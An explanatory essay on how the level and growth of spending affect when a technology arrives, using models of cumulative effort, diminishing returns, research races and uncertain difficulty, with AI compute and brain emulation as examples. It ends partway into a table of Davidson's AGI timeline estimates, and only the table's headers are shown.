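# How Resource Levels Change the Time to a Technology When Growth Is Not Sustained

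## What it means for resources to set the time to a technology

Developing a new technology takes money, labour and equipment, so forecasters have to assume how much of each it will get. Many assume that spending, computing power or the number of researchers will keep rising by some percentage every year until the technology works. If that growth stops, the technology might come a little later, much later or never. Which of these happens depends partly on how high annual spending is by then, because a rich society with a flat budget may still spend more each year than a poor society whose budget is growing fast.

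The question is a practical one for artificial intelligence. The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and experts disagree about whether such increases will continue. Companies may cut their investments sharply if the revenue does not come. Even slow growth is hard to sustain over long enough periods. At 2% a year, an economy becomes about 20 billion times larger in 1,200 years, and the blog Cold Takes uses similar arithmetic to question whether growth could continue at that pace for 10,000 years.

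Whole brain emulation is a useful second case because so few people work on it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of the brain's behaviour, while a simulation need only match the behaviour.

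Both technologies depend on compute, the amount of computation used to develop or run an AI system or a simulation. Researchers usually count it in floating point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The word can also mean the equipment that does the computing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it to cover specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them.

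### Level, growth and cumulative effort

The resource level, R, is the amount of real resources that go into a technology per year at a given time. The growth rate, g, is the percentage by which R rises from one year to the next, and growth is sustained if g stays roughly constant for as long as the forecast runs. A programme can have a high level without growing, as when it spends $50 billion every year for forty years, or grow fast from a low level, as when its spending doubles from $1 million to $2 million. The two are easy to confuse because a programme that grows fast soon has a high level.

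Cumulative effort is everything spent on the technology up to a given date, the sum of the resource levels of all the years so far. Suppose a technology needs a fixed amount of work, its difficulty D, before it functions. Cumulative effort has to reach D, and the resource level is the speed at which it gets there. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the same distinction in computing, between training compute, the total number of operations over a training run, and a processor's performance, the number of operations it can carry out per second. A slower machine can reach the same total if it runs for longer.

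Some round numbers show how far a high level can stand in for growth:

| Budget | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years | Total after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year, flat | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| $1 billion in the first year, doubling every year | $31 billion | $1,023 billion | $32,767 billion |
| $100 billion a year, flat | $500 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,500 billion |

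Total spending under the flat budget of $100 billion is higher than under the doubling budget for nine years, and the two totals are nearly equal in the tenth. After that, the doubling budget's total becomes much larger. Half of its spending over the first ten years happens in the tenth year. A forecast built on rapid growth therefore puts most of the work into its last few years, which the forecaster knows least about. If growth stops in year eight, most of the effort that the forecast counted on by year ten has not happened yet.

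### Wealth, share and price

What sets the resource level in the first place? It helps to split it into three factors:

R = wealth × share ÷ price

Wealth here means society's yearly economic output. The share is the fraction of that output spent on the technology, and the price is what a unit of the needed inputs costs, such as an hour of a researcher's time, a microscope or a quantity of compute.

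The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a technology that gets 0.001% of it has about $1 billion a year. Raising the share to 0.1% would give the technology about $100 billion a year, a hundredfold increase, without any economic growth. If the share stayed at 0.001%, the same increase would take about 233 years of economic growth at 2% a year, or 156 years at 3%.

Both shares are plausible. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even when overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. If we assume that each of those 5,000 people costs $200,000 a year, the field in its widest sense gets about $1 billion, or 0.001%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions announced investments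 of more than $100 billion in AI data centres. Companies will spread that money over several years, but it puts AI within reach of 0.1%.

A technology's share of the economy can only rise so far. A second hundredfold increase would take it from 0.1% to 10% of everything the economy produces, and a third would require ten times the economy's total output. In practice the limit comes far earlier, because people also want food, housing and hospitals. A society can raise the share quickly or slowly, but only by a limited factor in total, and that factor is larger for a technology that starts from a very small share.

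The same limit appears inside a single AI company. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how AI developers might agree to restrain themselves. In the model, total compute doubles every six months and is split among serving customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. Capability research normally gets half. A company that moved all its compute to capability research would double the compute for that research, as six months of ordinary growth would, but it could do this only once because it would have no other compute left to move.

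Economic growth raises a field's budget more slowly than increasing the field's share of the economy can, but the share cannot exceed 100%. An economy that grows at 2% a year for 233 years and then stops would remain a hundred times richer than it is now, so 0.001% of it would buy what 0.1% buys now, provided that prices have not changed. Some budgets are possible only with this kind of growth. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considers a research effort staffed by emulated human minds equivalent to a trillion or more ordinary people. He argues that the economy of such minds would have to grow a great deal before it could devote that much to one field, whatever share it chose.

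The proviso about prices matters a lot, though, because greater wealth buys proportionally more of an input only if the input's price does not rise with it. Skilled people's wages tend to rise along with everyone else's income. If skilled people are the scarce input, a society that becomes twice as rich per person, with the same population, can double its research budget and still employ only about as many researchers as before. They may have better equipment.

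A falling price, by contrast, acts like a larger budget. In brain mapping, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a small worm, and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The worm has 302 neurons, so its map cost about $5 million at the old price. At the new price, $5 million pays for about 50,000 neurons, which would have required 165 times as much money at the old price. These are best estimates for different animals, and the $100 figure does not apply to mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated and need more checking by hand.

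For AI, the input price has two parts. One is price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. The other is the amount of computation a given result requires, which falls as researchers find better algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, combines the two into one measure, effective compute. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and each result needs half as many, the dollar produces four times as much. In the model, a fourfold increase in effective compute has the same effect whether it comes from cheaper chips, better algorithms or a budget four times the size.

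The three factors have different prospects, so it matters which of them has driven growth so far. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, far outpacing the fall in computing costs. As a rough calculation, twenty doublings in ten years multiply compute by about a million. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, cheaper chips account for a factor of 32 over those ten years. The remaining factor of about 33,000 has to come mostly from spending. World output grew far less than that in a decade, so nearly all of the increase in spending came from a rising share of output.

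That kind of increase cannot continue for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in computation alone. If that cost tripled every year, a single run would cost more than the $100 trillion economy within twelve years.

Price declines also depend on funding. Sandberg and Bostrom sort the technologies that brain emulation needs by who pays for their progress. The mass market pays for better computers, so an emulation project gets cheaper computation without funding its development. Microscopy and image processing depend on research money and niche applications, where funding is smaller and less steady. A few tasks, such as physically handling very large numbers of tissue blocks, have hardly any customers outside brain emulation. If only the emulation budget stops growing, chips keep getting cheaper while progress on the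 specialised tasks slows. If the whole economy stops growing, the wealth factor weakens, and the price factor may too, because the market that pays for better chips may shrink.

More resources also speed up some kinds of progress more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom use the phrase "funding elasticity" for how strongly a bottleneck responds to extra money. They expect investment to help less when the bottleneck is an understanding of how neurons work than when it is scanning capacity or computer power, which a funder can increase by paying for more machines.

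### Why forecasters rely on exponential trends

There are two ways to conclude that something grows exponentially. One is to show that its growth is proportional to the amount already there. *On Limits to Growth* (1973) gives bacteria and industrial economies as examples, provided resources are abundant, and observes that many quantities grow this way "for a while". The other is to fit a curve to past data, as technology forecasters mostly do. Past trends give this method some support. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades, and Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* describes work by Santa Fe Institute researchers who found predictable trends across 62 technologies.

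Starr and Rudman made an early attempt to explain the growth of technology rather than just fit a curve to it. In *Parameters of Technological Growth* (1973), they argued that societal resources and societal expectations drive this growth. They described the "strength" of a technology as growing exponentially, with a time constant equal to the time it takes to improve by a factor of about 2.7. Lienhard writes in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979) that, in their account, the time constant depends on the potential payoff, the priority that society gives to improvement and the level of resources available for development. He points out that they did not quantify any of the three.

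Lienhard measured the result instead. For each of fourteen technologies, he asked by what factor, n, its quality improves in thirty years, roughly an engineer's working life. The accuracy of mechanical clocks about doubled every thirty years for five centuries (n = 1.95), while the speed of early computers improved at a rate of a trillionfold every thirty years. Technologies that began later improved faster, but he found that each technology's rate stayed constant once it had settled. For example, the speed of land vehicles grew at the same rate from 1803 to 1965.

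His definitions contribute to this result. Lienhard counts a technology as "complete" when invention can no longer improve it indefinitely, and as "replaced" when a new development changes its character, so his trends exclude some of the slowdowns and jumps that would break them. The efficiency of steam power plants follows his curve until about 1850 and then flattens as it approaches physical limits, and someone extrapolating in 1840 would have had no warning of the change. *Technological Forecasting*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, notes that an exponential looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

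Even when the trend holds, small differences in assumptions produce large differences in the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures for how much more compute the largest AI models could use by 2030, 125 times in its summary and roughly 3,000 times in its main text. Two extra years of fivefold annual growth would account for the gap.

What happens when spending levels off depends on whether a steady rate of improvement needs constant resources or growing ones. In Starr and Rudman's account, read literally, the *level* of resources sets the *rate* of improvement, so if the budget, payoff and priority stay constant, the technology keeps improving by the same percentage each year. Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress from growing compute think instead that inputs must keep growing to maintain the rate of improvement, so progress would begin to slow in the year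 that growth stops. Lienhard's curves don't show which view is right, because he did not measure spending. Land vehicles may have kept improving at the same rate through a century and a half of industrial growth because extra resources made no difference once the rate was set, or because the problems became harder about as fast as the resources grew.

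## How time depends on spending when the difficulty is known

Suppose a technology's difficulty D is known, roughly as engineers know how much rock they must dig through to build a tunnel. The arrival date then depends only on how much is spent and when. Few technologies are this predictable, but the same arithmetic applies to most of the harder cases.

### Flat, growing and shrinking budgets

If the resource level R never changes, cumulative effort after T years is R × T. It reaches D when

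T = D/R

so doubling the level halves the time.

If spending grows at a constant rate g, it equals R·e^(gt) after t years, where R is now the level at the start. Adding up the spending from today to year T gives (R/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Setting this total equal to D and solving for T gives

T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gD/R)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If spending shrinks at a constant rate d, the total after T years is (R/d)(1 − e^(−dT)). The second bracket approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so the programme's total spending stays below R/d however long it runs. A technology that needs more than that never arrives. If D is smaller than R/d, the time is

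T = −(1/d) · ln(1 − dD/R)

As an example, let D equal 100 years of effort at the present level.

| Starting level | Spending grows 3% a year | Spending stays flat | Spending shrinks 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 46 years | 100 years | never |
| Twice the present level | 31 years | 50 years | 92 years |
| Ten times the present level | 9 years | 10 years | 11 years |

A one-time rise in the level of spending matters most when spending isn't growing. Doubling the level saves 50 years if the budget is flat, but only about 16 if it grows at 3% a year. A budget growing at that rate would have doubled anyway after 23 years, so an immediate doubling can never save more than that, whatever D is. If the budget shrinks, the doubling determines whether the technology arrives at all. A programme that shrinks by 1.5% a year can only ever pay for about 67 years' worth of present effort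 if it starts at the present level, and 133 if it starts at twice that level.

At ten times the present level, the growth rate hardly matters, but only if D is fairly small, because the project then ends before growth or decline has changed the budget much. If D is 100 years of present effort, a flat budget has to be about 2.2 times the present level to finish as early as one that starts at the present level and grows by 3% a year. If D is 10,000 years, the growing budget finishes in about 190 years, and a flat one would have to be 53 times the present level to match it.

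If growth stops partway, the technology arrives later, and the proportional delay is larger when the assumed growth is faster. In the example with 3% growth, a stop halfway, after 23 years, delays the technology by about ten years. If spending instead doubles every year, the technology arrives after about six years, but it takes about 14 if growth stops after three.

### Spending that buys less than proportional speed

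These formulas treat a year of doubled spending as worth two years of ordinary spending, but it is usually worth less. When a field doubles its staff, some of the new people repeat each other's experiments, and the best-qualified people were probably working there already. Economists describe this with an exponent, λ, the returns to parallel effort. At R times the spending, research goes R^λ times as fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies λ this way to the labour in AI research.

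With λ = 1, doubling the spending doubles the speed, so a project that would take 100 years at the present flat budget takes 50. With λ = 0.5, doubling the spending raises the speed by a factor of only 1.41, so the project takes 71 years. Halving the time would require four times the annual budget. The faster project also costs more in total, since 71 years at twice the present budget adds up to about 141 years of present spending. D must then represent effective effort rather than money, because the total money needed depends on how fast people spend it.

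A value of λ below 1 also makes growth in spending less useful. With λ = 0.5, spending that grows by 3% a year raises the speed of research by only 1.5% a year, and the technology takes 61 years instead of 46. But the lower exponent also reduces the effect of a decline. If spending shrinks by 1.5% a year from its present level, speed falls by only about 0.75% a year, and the technology arrives after about 185 years, whereas with λ = 1 it would never arrive.

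Very small fields may be an exception. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) allows for an initial range in which each extra dollar adds more than the one before, with diminishing returns after that. A laboratory that cannot quite afford its first electron microscope is in that range. Brain emulation, with a few hundred people working directly on it, might also be in that range, at least for some of its tasks.

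Serial time also limits how much spending can speed up research, because some steps have to wait for the result of an earlier one and each step may have a minimum length. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of research that relies on growing cultures of bacteria. A laboratory with more money can start more cultures at once, but they won't grow any faster. In AI, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that some delay between obtaining compute and deploying a model is unavoidable, if only because training takes time.

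Suppose that 20 of the 100 years are serial and the other 80 shrink in inverse proportion to spending. Doubling spending then cuts the total to 60 years, and multiplying it by ten cuts the total to 28. Multiplying it by a hundred saves about seven more years than multiplying it by ten, and no amount of spending brings the total below 20. If λ is also 0.5 for the compressible part, ten times the spending gives a total of about 45 years.

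Serial time also makes the end of growth less important for a project that is already well funded. With λ = 1, doubling the budget from ten times the present level would shorten the time from 28 years to 24. Doubling it from the present level would shorten the time by 40 years.

### When each improvement makes the next one harder

Most technologies improve by degrees, and the work that the next improvement needs may depend on how far the technology has already come. Let A be the level of the technology, such as the speed of a scanner or the efficiency of an algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues use an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones (1995). With R for research inputs, it is

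dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

The left side is the rate at which A improves, and k is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 0, a flat budget produces the same percentage improvement every year, as in a literal reading of Starr and Rudman's account. If β is 1, a flat budget adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement falls. If β is greater than 1, the absolute amount also falls.

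For constant R, the equation has an exact solution. Moving all the terms in A to one side gives A^(β−1) dA = kR^λ dt, and adding up both sides from the starting level A₀ gives

(A^β − A₀^β)/β = kR^λ · t

or, solving for A,

A(t) = (A₀^β + βkR^λ · t)^(1/β)

For any β above 0, technology eventually grows like a power of time. This is the square of time if β is 0.5, linear growth if β is 1 and the square root of time if β is 2. Only β = 0 gives exponential growth. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, derive the same family of curves and call β the "damping coefficient", because a larger β makes the growth rate fall faster.

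The next table shows how long it takes to reach three targets with a flat budget. In every row, the technology initially improves by 5% a year.

| β | Twice the starting level | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 years | 46 years | 92 years |
| 0.5 | 17 years | 86 years | 360 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 180 years | 1,980 years |
| 2 | 30 years | 990 years | about 100,000 years |

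Rising difficulty barely delays a nearby target but can make a distant one practically unreachable. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about β without much harm when expecting a technology after one more doubling, but needs a good estimate of β when expecting it after a hundredfold improvement.

Rearranging the solution gives the time to a target level A*:

T = (A*^β − A₀^β) / (βk) × R^(−λ)

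The first part depends on the target and on β but not on spending. It represents the work the target needs, as D did in the simple case. Spending enters only through R^(−λ), so λ determines how much a higher level of spending shortens the time. If λ is 1, doubling a flat budget halves every entry in the table, whether it is 14 years or 100,000.

If spending grows, the technology can keep improving exponentially even though ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues show that its growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the inputs. With both exponents equal to 1, 3% growth in spending sustains 3% growth in the technology. When spending stops growing, the improvement rate falls gradually from λg/β, where g is the earlier growth rate of spending, and reaches half that level after 1/(λg) years, whatever β is. The faster spending had been growing, the sooner this happens. With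 λ = 1, it takes 33 years if spending had been growing at 3% a year, but only about 17 months if spending had been doubling every year.

Groth and colleagues wrote partly to dispute the habit of treating any growth slower than exponential as stagnation. They quote Young (1998), who concluded that development "grinds to a halt" in Jones's setting unless existing knowledge helps new research enough to keep growth constant. They find that with a constant population, the result depends on how much weight a planner gives to future generations. If the planner counts all generations equally, some people can stay in research, and knowledge and output may then grow without limit at an ever lower percentage rate. A planner who discounts the future eventually moves everyone from research into manufacturing, and progress stops.

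Forecasters can easily overlook that difference. The research equation puts no ceiling on the technology if the budget stays flat, but it does if the budget shrinks by a constant percentage forever, because total effective effort is then finite.

The equation also has weaknesses. It does not account for physical limits like the one that flattened Lienhard's curve for steam power plants, and it treats β as the same at every stage of a technology. There is also no single natural value for β. Groth and colleagues fitted their curve to growth in output per person in rich countries after the Second World War and got damping coefficients from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany, though they caution that the countries may instead have been settling into exponential growth.

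### Research as a race with an annual chance of success

Economists who study competition between firms often treat discovery as partly a matter of luck. In Loury's model, each firm makes a single investment x at the start, which gives it a constant success rate h(x). The probability that the firm has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−h(x)t), and its expected time to success is 1/h(x). *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes this as a standard way to model such competition.

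The success rate is very nearly the chance of success in a given year if there has been none so far. If it is 1% a year, the expected wait is 100 years, with an even chance of success within 69 years and a 37% chance that the technology takes more than a century. If doubling spending doubles the rate, it halves both the average and the median wait, as T = D/R implies. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that in the classic patent-race models, the rate rises with investment at a diminishing pace. Doubling spending then cuts the wait by less than half, as it does when λ is below 1.

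Loury also asked how the number of competitors, n, affects the date. If identical firms work independently, their rates add, and the expected time to the first success is 1/(n·h(x)). Each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because a rival reduces its chance of winning but not its costs. The first success still comes earlier. For example, if one firm alone would have a success rate of 2% a year and two competing firms would each have a rate of 1.8%, the combined rate with two firms is 3.6%, and the expected wait falls from 50 years to about 28.

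*Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), a reply to Loury's paper of the same title, changed how firms pay. Its firms pay a fixed cost at the start, then spend a certain amount per year until one of them makes the discovery. A rival then reduces a firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward, since the rival's success would end everyone's spending. This reverses the effect of rivals on investment, so each firm spends more per year when it has more rivals. Doraszelski describes what looks like an example of this, in which the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998.

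In both models, firms choose the resource level. A larger prize makes more investment worthwhile, so a richer society that would pay more for the finished technology could get it sooner even if spending did not grow during the race. The models also predict flat spending. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) explains that if the success rate and the prize do not change, the race looks the same every year until someone wins. A firm therefore has no reason to change its annual budget.

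This rests on the rather strong assumption that past research has no effect on the present chance of success, which is why Gilbert calls such races "memory-less". If the chance of success is 1% a year, the expected wait is still 100 years after fifty years of failure, whereas a programme with a fixed difficulty of 100 years would be half finished. Gilbert contrasts these races with models in which a firm is certain to make the discovery once its cumulative research passes a threshold, which is the same quantity as D.

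Doraszelski's model lies between the two. A firm's success rate depends on its current research and on a stock of knowledge from earlier research, which may lose some percentage each year as people leave and organisations forget. With a flat budget, if the firm forgets nothing, its knowledge and its annual chance of success keep growing. If it forgets 5% a year, its knowledge levels off at 20 years' worth of research, and its annual chance is constant after that.

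Higher spending also shortens the wait by less when knowledge takes time to build up. If the success rate is proportional to the stock of knowledge from past research, and none of that knowledge is lost, doubling the annual budget doubles the success rate at every date. But it shortens the median wait by only 29%, as if λ were 0.5, because the richer firm accumulates knowledge faster but has fewer years to do so before its earlier median date.

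### How a fixed budget could give accelerating progress

Under the research equation with β above 0, progress slows once the budget is flat. A simulation on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, gives the opposite result. It is a small model of a civilisation that works on research projects, each of which is a list of tasks. Finishing a project lets the civilisation do new types of task and do some old ones faster.

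The user can choose how much research goes on at once. The "100 doable projects" setting represents a fixed research budget, with 100 feasible projects under way at any time. "All projects all the time" represents funding so generous that only the tasks themselves limit the pace. Two other settings let research effort rise as projects finish or as technology advances. Without this link between progress and effort, under both the fixed and the unlimited budget, the number of finished projects still typically grew exponentially or faster, and some runs ended in a nearly vertical rise. The author had expected removing the link to slow progress a lot. Stagnation occurred only occasionally, very early in a run.

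The model has diminishing returns because larger projects need exponentially more tasks, easy projects tend to finish first, and a bonus speeds up a task only if it beats the best speed so far. Two sources of increasing returns outweigh these effects. Faster tasks shorten all later projects that use them, and new types of task open up new projects, some of which are easy.

These rules produce a different β in the research equation. With 100 projects always under way, the number finished per year can rise only if the average project takes less time. For the total number of finished projects to grow exponentially, the number finished per year has to rise in proportion to that total. If A stands for the total, exponential growth means β = 0, and faster growth means that β is negative and ideas in effect get easier. The simulation therefore shows what happens if tools improve quickly enough to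 overcome rising difficulty, but it gives no evidence that real tools do.

The results also call for caution because the author had done only a handful of runs, had not compared the settings systematically, and worried that the results depended on the probability distributions used to generate the projects. The pattern of growth also depends on the measure. The number of finished projects shot upwards, while the share of tasks that research had made faster rose in a jumpy but roughly straight line. And a budget of 100 projects is only roughly a budget of money, since a late project may use tools that would have been extremely expensive earlier.

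In a result relevant to serial time, growth continued even when the author prevented a substantial fraction of task types from improving. The author was unsure why, but one plausible reason is that projects without those tasks could still speed up. The result gives little reason to expect one particular technology sooner if it needs one of the slow tasks, because progress elsewhere does not bring it much closer.

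AI research has a more direct form of this feedback, because better AI software could do some of the research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers research that AI systems carry out on a fixed stock of hardware. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so effective research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the research equation gives

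dA/dt = k · A^(1−β+λ)

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows to growth as a power of time if λ is smaller. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) measures the returns to research by the ratio λ/β. It reports that the returns in AI software may be high enough for acceleration, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

Automated researchers also need compute for their experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of it. If researchers are a poor substitute for compute, a fixed stock of compute caps effective research effort, however many automated researchers there are. Acceleration then requires β to be negative, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have produced accelerating progress without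 automation.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds another bottleneck, the tasks that only humans can do. In its model, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two processes allows: the growth of effective compute, and the shrinking of the human-only share of research. Cheaper copies of today's AI systems would not be enough if people still had to do an essential part of the work.

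Even with favourable returns, the acceleration would be temporary. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates that once AI systems have fully automated AI research, software improvements alone would have about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of packing in more than ten. The calculation assumes that software efficiency can rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before it reaches effective limits, a range that Forethought equates with 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress.

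## How time depends on spending when the difficulty is unknown

The formulas so far require a value for D, which is unknown for many technologies. A government can usually estimate the cost of a railway to within a factor of two or three, but nobody can estimate how much more research an economical fusion reactor needs, even to within a factor of ten.

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for such problems in a series of essays on research priorities, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model keeps the threshold D but allows it to lie anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude.

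### Why each doubling of effort counts the same

Suppose D lies somewhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and a forecaster has no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. D is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. This is a log-uniform distribution, which Cotton-Barratt calls the "box model". The chance of success by the time cumulative effort reaches z is

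P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, so every doubling of cumulative effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. If y is 100 times x, each doubling adds about 15 percentage points. For a field that has spent $1 million, the next doubling costs another $1 million and the sixth costs $32 million, but both bring the same increase.

If a field has spent z without success, D must be greater than z. If researchers have learned nothing else, z becomes the new lower limit on D, and the chance of success by the time total spending reaches Z is ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z).

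Whole research fields provide some evidence for this pattern. Cotton-Barratt argues that if a field contains many unrelated problems of very different difficulty, its results should rise with the logarithm of its resources. Exponentially growing resources would then produce results at a steady rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries, and the number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially. However, the same records would also fit a field whose pace of discovery was steady regardless of spending. Cotton-Barratt also expects the rule to fail early in a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower.

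In one of his illustrations, medical research spending grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, or 30 months over 50 years. If spending stopped growing today and returns were logarithmic, the gain over the same 50 years would be about 18 months.

### Growing and flat budgets

If a field's spending has always grown at rate g, its total spending so far is about R/g. At 5% growth, that is 20 years' worth of the present budget. As long as the growth continues, cumulative effort also grows by 5% a year, so its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Seen from today, the annual chance of success is therefore constant,

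g / ln(y/z)

until cumulative effort reaches y.

With a flat budget, cumulative effort after t years is z + Rt, and the annual chance seen from today is

R / ((z + Rt) · ln(y/z))

This falls in inverse proportion to cumulative effort. The field does the same amount of work each year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of the work already done.

Suppose a field has spent 20 years' worth of its present budget, and the upper limit y is 100 times that effort. As seen from today, the annual chance of success starts at about 1.1% whether spending grows 5% a year or stays flat. With growth, it stays at 1.1% for 92 years, until cumulative effort reaches the upper limit. With flat spending, it falls to about 0.5% after 20 years and 0.1% after 180.

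The chance of success reaches 50% when cumulative effort is ten times its present level, which is halfway to the upper limit on a logarithmic scale. A budget growing at 5% a year reaches that level in ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 years. A flat budget takes 180 years, because it must add nine times the past total.

| Spending | Chance within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Even-odds date |
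|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5% a year | 22% | 54% | 100% | 46 years |
| Flat at the present level | 15% | 27% | 39% | 180 years |
| Flat at twice that level | 24% | 39% | 52% | 90 years |
| Flat at four times that level | 35% | 52% | 66% | 45 years |
| Flat at ten times that level | 52% | 71% | 85% | 18 years |

A flat budget needs to be about four times the present level to match the even-odds date of the growing one. The two are not equivalent, though. The higher flat budget has the better chance of an early success, and the growing budget overtakes it later. (The 100% in the first row follows from assuming a firm upper limit.)

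Doubling a flat budget halves the time needed to reach any given chance of success. But by any fixed date it at most doubles cumulative effort, which raises the chance of success by at most 15 percentage points. A tenfold rise in the budget adds at most 50 points. If the budget stayed a constant share of output and the economy grew 2% a year, that rise would take 116 years.

If the budget grows at 5% for 23 years and then stays flat, the time to reach even odds of success rises from 46 years to about 66. The slowdown is gentle at first. While spending grows at 5%, cumulative effort doubles every 14 years. After growth stops, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after that 40, and the third 80. If spending had been doubling every year before it levelled off, those three doublings would take about 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years. The annual chance of success therefore falls more abruptly after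 faster growth, which is part of the reasoning behind the claim that advanced AI will arrive by about 2030 or much later.

A shrinking budget can rule the technology out when D is known to be large, but when D is unknown, some chance of success remains. If spending falls by 1.5% a year from its present level, the technology in the example has a 32% chance of ever arriving. Starting the same decline from twice the present level raises the chance to 44%.

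Cotton-Barratt also calculates the effect of a single extra contribution. If the solution would have come in year n, when annual spending is R(n), an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R(n) years. A donation equal to the current annual budget therefore brings the solution forward by a year if spending stays flat. If spending grows at 5% a year and the solution would have come in 46 years, the annual budget is ten times as large by then, so the same donation brings it forward by only about five weeks.

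The annual chance of success is different if we know that the problem is still unsolved when the year begins. Under 5% growth, this conditional chance rises from 1.1% today to 2.2% after 46 years, because fewer possible values of D remain. With flat spending, it falls for about 700 years, to 0.14%, then rises as total spending nears the upper limit on D.

### Difficulty without an upper limit

A forecaster may be unable to name any upper limit. The usual alternative is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of still having no success when cumulative effort has grown from z to Z is

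(z/Z)^α

A smaller α means a greater chance that the problem is extremely hard. This distribution suits someone who has no idea of the scale of the problem, because the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed stays at 1 − 2^(−α) however many doublings have failed. In the log-uniform model, each doubling has the same chance of success as seen from today, but the chance that the next one will succeed rises after each failure.

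With α = 0.3, the Pareto distribution gives the same even-odds dates as the example, about 46 years with 5% growth and 180 with flat spending. But it leaves a 25% chance that D is more than 100 times past effort, a possibility the log-uniform model excludes. If spending grows at 5%, the annual chance of success, given no success so far, stays at about 1.5%. If spending is flat, that chance starts at about 1.5%, falls to about 0.15% after 180 years, and keeps falling.

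In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs, not when AGI would arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, includes their comparison with an aircraft that starts "taxiing to the runway" before it takes off. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to prepare for an early date than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a normal distribution.

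### Davidson's estimates for advanced AI

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He deliberately left out what AI systems had achieved. His estimates start from the end of 2020, so they are now useful mainly for showing how the forecast changes with different assumptions about resources.

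The basic version, as explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for such cases, gives the first year even odds of success and leads to a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considered even odds absurdly high for an ambitious research goal. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and chose 1 in 300 for the first year. After 64 years of failure, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance for 2021 through 2036 is about 4%.

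In this version, a year counts the same whether the field has ten researchers or ten thousand. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
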